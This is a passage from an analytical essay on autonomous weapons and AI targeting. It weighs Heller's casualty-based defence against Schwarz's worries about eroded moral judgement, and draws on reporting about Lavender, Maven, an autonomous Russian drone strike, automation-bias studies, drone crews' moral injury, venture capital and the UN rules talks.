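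Heller replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that his two critics must choose between two positions. If they reject comparing machines with humans in principle, they would forbid a machine even if it killed fewer civilians. If they only predict that machines will never do better, they should change their minds when the evidence shows otherwise. Heller thinks they waver between these positions, and their text supports his reading.

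Heller grants that nobody should trust the manufacturers, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. He says machines may do better at sea and in the air fairly soon, but perhaps never in dense cities. But he thinks the complaint about training data also applies to soldiers, because no army can rehearse every situation or expose recruits to a realistic fear of death. He says automation bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that the danger when it is right is a person ignoring it. He adds that his own view is at least falsifiable.

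The legal scholar Marta Bo raised a different difficulty in another contribution to the Harvard National Security Journal's *Heller Symposium*. She argued that armies mostly pair people with machines, so the useful question is how the pair performs. Heller accepts that this matters. Schwarz's claims are therefore relevant by his own standard, because an operator who has stopped thinking is part of the system whose results he wants to measure.

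### Ten civilians or six

Suppose soldiers would kill ten civilians in taking a town, while an autonomous system would kill six and achieve the same military result. Heller would use the autonomous system. Someone who objects to such weapons in principle would send the soldiers, and has to accept four more deaths. Schwarz and Renic never say outright that they would accept this.

A middle position holds that a machine's lack of judgement counts against it but can be outweighed. Heller quotes the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who allow that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh the fact that a machine does not act for the right reasons. Someone who takes this view could reject the machine if it caused six deaths and accept it if it caused one.

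Could Schwarz use the book's attack on counting to resist the figures? Neither side made the following replies with numbers, so they are reconstructions.

The first objection concerns who counts as a fighter, a doubt that already arose over the strike on the compound. If investigators later find that five of the "fighters" were civilians, then the machine has killed 11 civilians and the soldiers did better. But answering this objection only requires a more honest count.

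A second reply is about how often the weapon is used. If the machine makes attacks so cheap and easy that a commander orders two instead of one, the two together kill 12 civilians instead of ten. Heyns had warned of something similar in 2013, and Heller's concession about easier wars supports the same reply.

The calculation can also include de-skilling. Suppose soldiers alone would kill 1,000 civilians in 100 operations, an average of 10 per operation, while machines would average six. If machines handle 80 of the operations, they kill 480 civilians, and the out-of-practice soldiers handling the other 20 would have to average more than 26 for the total to pass 1,000. If machines handle only half of the operations, the soldiers would have to average more than 14. De-skilling would therefore have to be severe to reverse Heller's conclusion in the first case, but only moderate in the second.

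All three replies can be tested, and a defender of Schwarz who used them would have accepted Heller's terms. They do not address the moral premise that someone ought to judge each killing. No casualty figure could refute that premise, or Heller's own premise that civilian deaths and needless suffering matter most. When Heller calls his position falsifiable, he is unfairly comparing his forecast that machines will improve with his opponents' values.

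His objection is stronger against their other claims. Schwarz and Renic say that autonomous weapons could make war more violent, which is a claim about quantities, so they cannot make it and also refuse to compare. The same applies to moral atrophy, which is supposed to be a change in real people. They can reject counting when they argue that killing without judgement is wrong, but not when they claim that people are ceasing to judge.

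Heller needs that second claim to be false, or at least exaggerated. His scheme relies on people who can certify a weapon and recognise when a street is unlike anything in its tests. If years of working with such systems dull that ability, his safeguard fails where he most depends on it. This too is a reconstruction, but it suggests an experiment that both sides have reason to want. Researchers could plant errors in targeting software and see whether experienced users catch fewer of them than officers who have never relied on such software.

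## AI targeting in war and the evidence on human judgement, 2023 to 2026

If targeting software weakens moral judgement, the people who approve its targets should approve them faster, refuse less often and feel less responsible for the deaths. Their army should also attack more, because each attack takes less effort. But all of these changes could have other causes. A commander can order officers to hurry, and a country that has just been attacked will strike back hard with or without software. A good test would compare similar officers, under the same orders, with and without the software. The reporting from recent wars includes some numbers but falls well short of such a test.

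### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. His article for +972 Magazine relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. As Fortune (2024) summarised it, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many supposed characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. A related system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, a third system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to their family.

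Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to check why the machine had selected someone or examine the underlying intelligence. In the passage Longreads (2024) reprinted, one officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". He normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

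If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. More time would not have helped much if officers had used it only to confirm that each target was male, because that check removes women from the list but not men whom the software wrongly identified as militants.

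The army denied this account, calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army was stating its rules and the officers were describing what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Fortune could not verify the officers' claims, and the 20-second and 10 per cent figures remain allegations from people whom outsiders cannot question.

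If the officers are right, approvals did get faster. Abraham reports that officers had previously gone through a long procedure before the army would designate one person as a target. But the army had reserved that procedure for senior commanders. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank, and no staff could have examined so many people in the old way. The army seems to have decided to kill far more people first, and the software made this practical. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also notes the allegation that the air campaign contained "an element of revenge", which does not fit the dispassionate killing that Renic and Schwarz described.

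The testimony about responsibility fits Schwarz's account better. One officer told reporters that everyone had lost people on 7 October and that the machine worked objectively, "making it easier on us", according to Ynetnews. This resembles the process in which people come to treat a machine as an authority because they think it is neutral. Yet some of the same officers were troubled enough to talk to a journalist. They had gone along with the procedure but could still see what was wrong with it, at least afterwards. The most helpful figure would be the number of targets officers refused before and after Lavender, but none of these reports includes it.

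### Eighty targets an hour

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find objects in drone footage. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps generate targets. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

That comparison is more useful than a single figure from Gaza. The time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. The effect on judgement depends on what the operator used to do in the lost 75 seconds, which the hourly rate doesn't show. If the operator was copying coordinates between programs, the judgement may be as careful as before, but if the operator was considering whether the building was correctly labelled, Schwarz has a case.

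Luke Moffett, who has written a book on military algorithms, reports in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that by 2026 Maven was helping to generate over 1,000 targets a day. He adds that the United States bombed more targets in the first 100 hours of its war with Iran than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months. The thesis predicts such an increase in attacks, but the two wars are hard to compare. The United States launched a sudden assault on a state with bases and missile sites, while the coalition fought a slow campaign against an armed group living among civilians.

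On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of that war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data rather than the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime because the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

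Neither finding shows that software had weakened anyone's judgement. Armies made this kind of mistake long before Maven. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after American planners relied on faulty maps and databases. But checking an old label takes time, and a system that supplies 1,000 targets a day leaves less time for each unless the army also adds people to check them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

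On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been choosing its own target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The module from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could examine its terrain images and code for the kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

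Ukrainian officials and experts who reconstructed the attack believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, look for something like a propane tank, and attack it. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians by anyone. The newspaper's reporters photographed modules in two other drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three.

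This strike cannot show whether software makes people approve targets carelessly, because nobody approved the final target. It bears on the older argument between Heyns, who held that a person must consider the case at hand, and defenders of such weapons, who say they only carry out somebody's intention. Somebody did intend to attack a petrol station in a city, and may have judged the attack acceptable or never considered who would be there. The machine's error was in steering. A better pilot might have missed the building and hit the propane tanks, with people still running for shelter nearby. For Schwarz, the decision made before the launch would most need explaining.

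A rushed approval raises a different problem, because the officer has a chance to refuse. If officers rarely refuse, researchers can study, even in peacetime, whether the cause is the software, the workload or the officers' orders.

### What people do when the machine disagrees

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how easily a robot could change someone's mind. In two experiments, more than 500 people saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they could keep or change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's responses were random.

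When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions about two-thirds of the time overall. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians harmed by drone strikes and urged them to take the task seriously, so indifference is unlikely to explain the reversals.

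This experiment is good evidence that people defer to a machine, but weak evidence that they lose moral judgement. Participants had to remember a mark they had only glimpsed. Someone who remembered it poorly might reasonably rely on the machine's advice, and they had no way of knowing that the advice was random. A trained analyst with a video and a file has more evidence to check such advice against. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it cannot show whether people's judgement gets worse with practice.

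In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied how experience with AI affects people's reliance on it. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the system. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

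That curve fits poorly with the idea that contact with machines steadily makes people more submissive. It also suggests that a short army course on AI might take recruits from distrust to overconfidence and leave them there. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time. Their respondents were members of the public, and knowing about AI is different from spending five years approving its targets. Testing for de-skilling would require a study that follows the same officers over time.

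### Crews who cannot forget

Some of the strongest evidence against the book's picture of drone warfare comes from the crews. Former drone operators have described in detail their moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. A person cannot suffer it without having made a moral judgement, even if it came too late. It is harder to establish how common moral injury is. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators for a 2014 article and found that 4.3 per cent had symptoms severe enough for post-traumatic stress disorder, a related but different condition that can follow from fear or horror without any sense of wrongdoing.

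Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, suggested why distance might fail to protect drone crews. In *Drones, Information Technology, and Distance* (2013), he accepted that fighting through a screen can make killing easier by hiding the opponent's face and vulnerable body, but argued that surveillance can reveal them again. A crew that follows a man for weeks may see him play with his children and eat with his neighbours, and come to see him as a person again. Coeckelbergh called this "empathic bridging".

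Coeckelbergh's argument counts against any claim that screens alone remove moral judgement from killing. But it supports Schwarz's thesis when applied to newer systems, because the empathy he describes takes time to develop. An officer who has only a name and 20 seconds to decide cannot observe the target's daily life. If Coeckelbergh is right, time spent watching a target matters more than physical distance.

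Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines would spare crews this distress. They have a point, because a soldier's breakdown is a real harm and nobody should welcome it as proof that soldiers still have a conscience. But moral injury also prompts people to refuse orders or to speak publicly about those they have carried out, and an army that replaces these people with machines loses that warning. Software that only recommends targets would not necessarily spare anyone distress either. An officer who approves a strike in a hurry and later learns that it killed a family may regret it just as much as one who had more time to judge.

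### The investors' clock

Schwarz's earlier explanations began with ideas about life and technology, or with what happens to a person at a screen. They left open who wanted the killing to go so fast. She was already writing about money in *Unicorns for Uniforms* (Schwarz, 2024), and she gave the full argument in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025). There she argues that venture capital, which is investment in young companies that will probably fail but might grow enormously, is changing how armies think.

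About 6 per cent of venture deals produce 60 per cent of the returns, so the few successes have to pay for everything else and may need to grow 50 or 100 times. Investors usually want their money back within about ten years. A startup has to show a higher valuation every 12 to 18 months to raise more, but the Pentagon typically took 18 to 24 months to finalise a contract. Schwarz concludes from this that investors had to change how the Pentagon buys. They hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials, lobbied for quicker purchasing and warned of an imminent war with China. Palantir, the data company that now supplies Maven, sued the US Army in 2016 for shutting it out of a competition, and later won the contract, worth $823 million.

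Schwarz finds the results in the Pentagon's language and rules. A 2022 guidebook recommends failing fast and cheaply. Officials increasingly use agreements that bypass normal purchasing regulations and receive less oversight. The Replicator programme set out to buy thousands of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months, a timetable that suits investors. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she added that companies need live wars to test and improve their products, so a whole industry comes to depend on conflict.

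Schwarz (2026), in *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, gives a more direct example of how incentives reach the front. Brave1, a Ukrainian scheme, lets soldiers obtain weapons with points. Destroying a tank earns 40 points and killing a Russian soldier about a dozen. This seems similar to the body count in Vietnam, except that soldiers can exchange the points for weapons. But Ukraine is fighting off an invasion and has good reason to send scarce drones to the units that use them best.

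The financial argument explains the pressure for speed better than biopolitics did. Auditors could check parts of it by comparing error rates in weapons bought through the fast and slow routes, but Schwarz makes no such comparison. She grants that defence might benefit from more agility and some autonomy. Her evidence shows that officials have adopted investors' vocabulary and loosened their rules, but it does not show that anyone approves a strike with less thought. The best-known case, Lavender, also fits the argument badly because, according to the Guardian, it was developed by the Israeli army's own intelligence Unit 8200 rather than a company backed by venture capital.

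In Death Machines, Schwarz described an ethics reduced to procedure. In her 2025 essay "On the new demise of ethics", she goes further, arguing that the procedure itself is disappearing and that the new weapons leave no room for ethics "to thrive, not even as a calculation". Once the protection of civilians becomes a variable, whoever has power can adjust it. The officers' reports that the army in Gaza tolerated many civilian deaths for one senior militant are at least consistent with that. Schwarz told the Carnegie Council that audiences now often ask her whether ethics is a luxury in war.

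Those questioners present a different problem from the operator in her earlier work. An operator who trusts the software too much might do better with more time and training, but someone who has decided that the enemy's conduct cancels the duty to spare civilians has made a bad moral judgement.

### Rules for the approver

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), from The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. Governments did not decide whether the text will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

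Such rules could meet Schwarz's most practical concerns. They could forbid a drone to choose its own target in a city, as the one in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. They could also require that the person in control has enough time and information to question a target and the authority to refuse it, and that armies record how often people do so. The rules might not cover Lavender and Maven, because those systems recommend targets for a person to approve, and the talks concern weapons that attack without such approval. Governments could extend the same requirements to recommendations and easily set a minimum time per target, but an officer could still spend all of that time checking that the target is a man.
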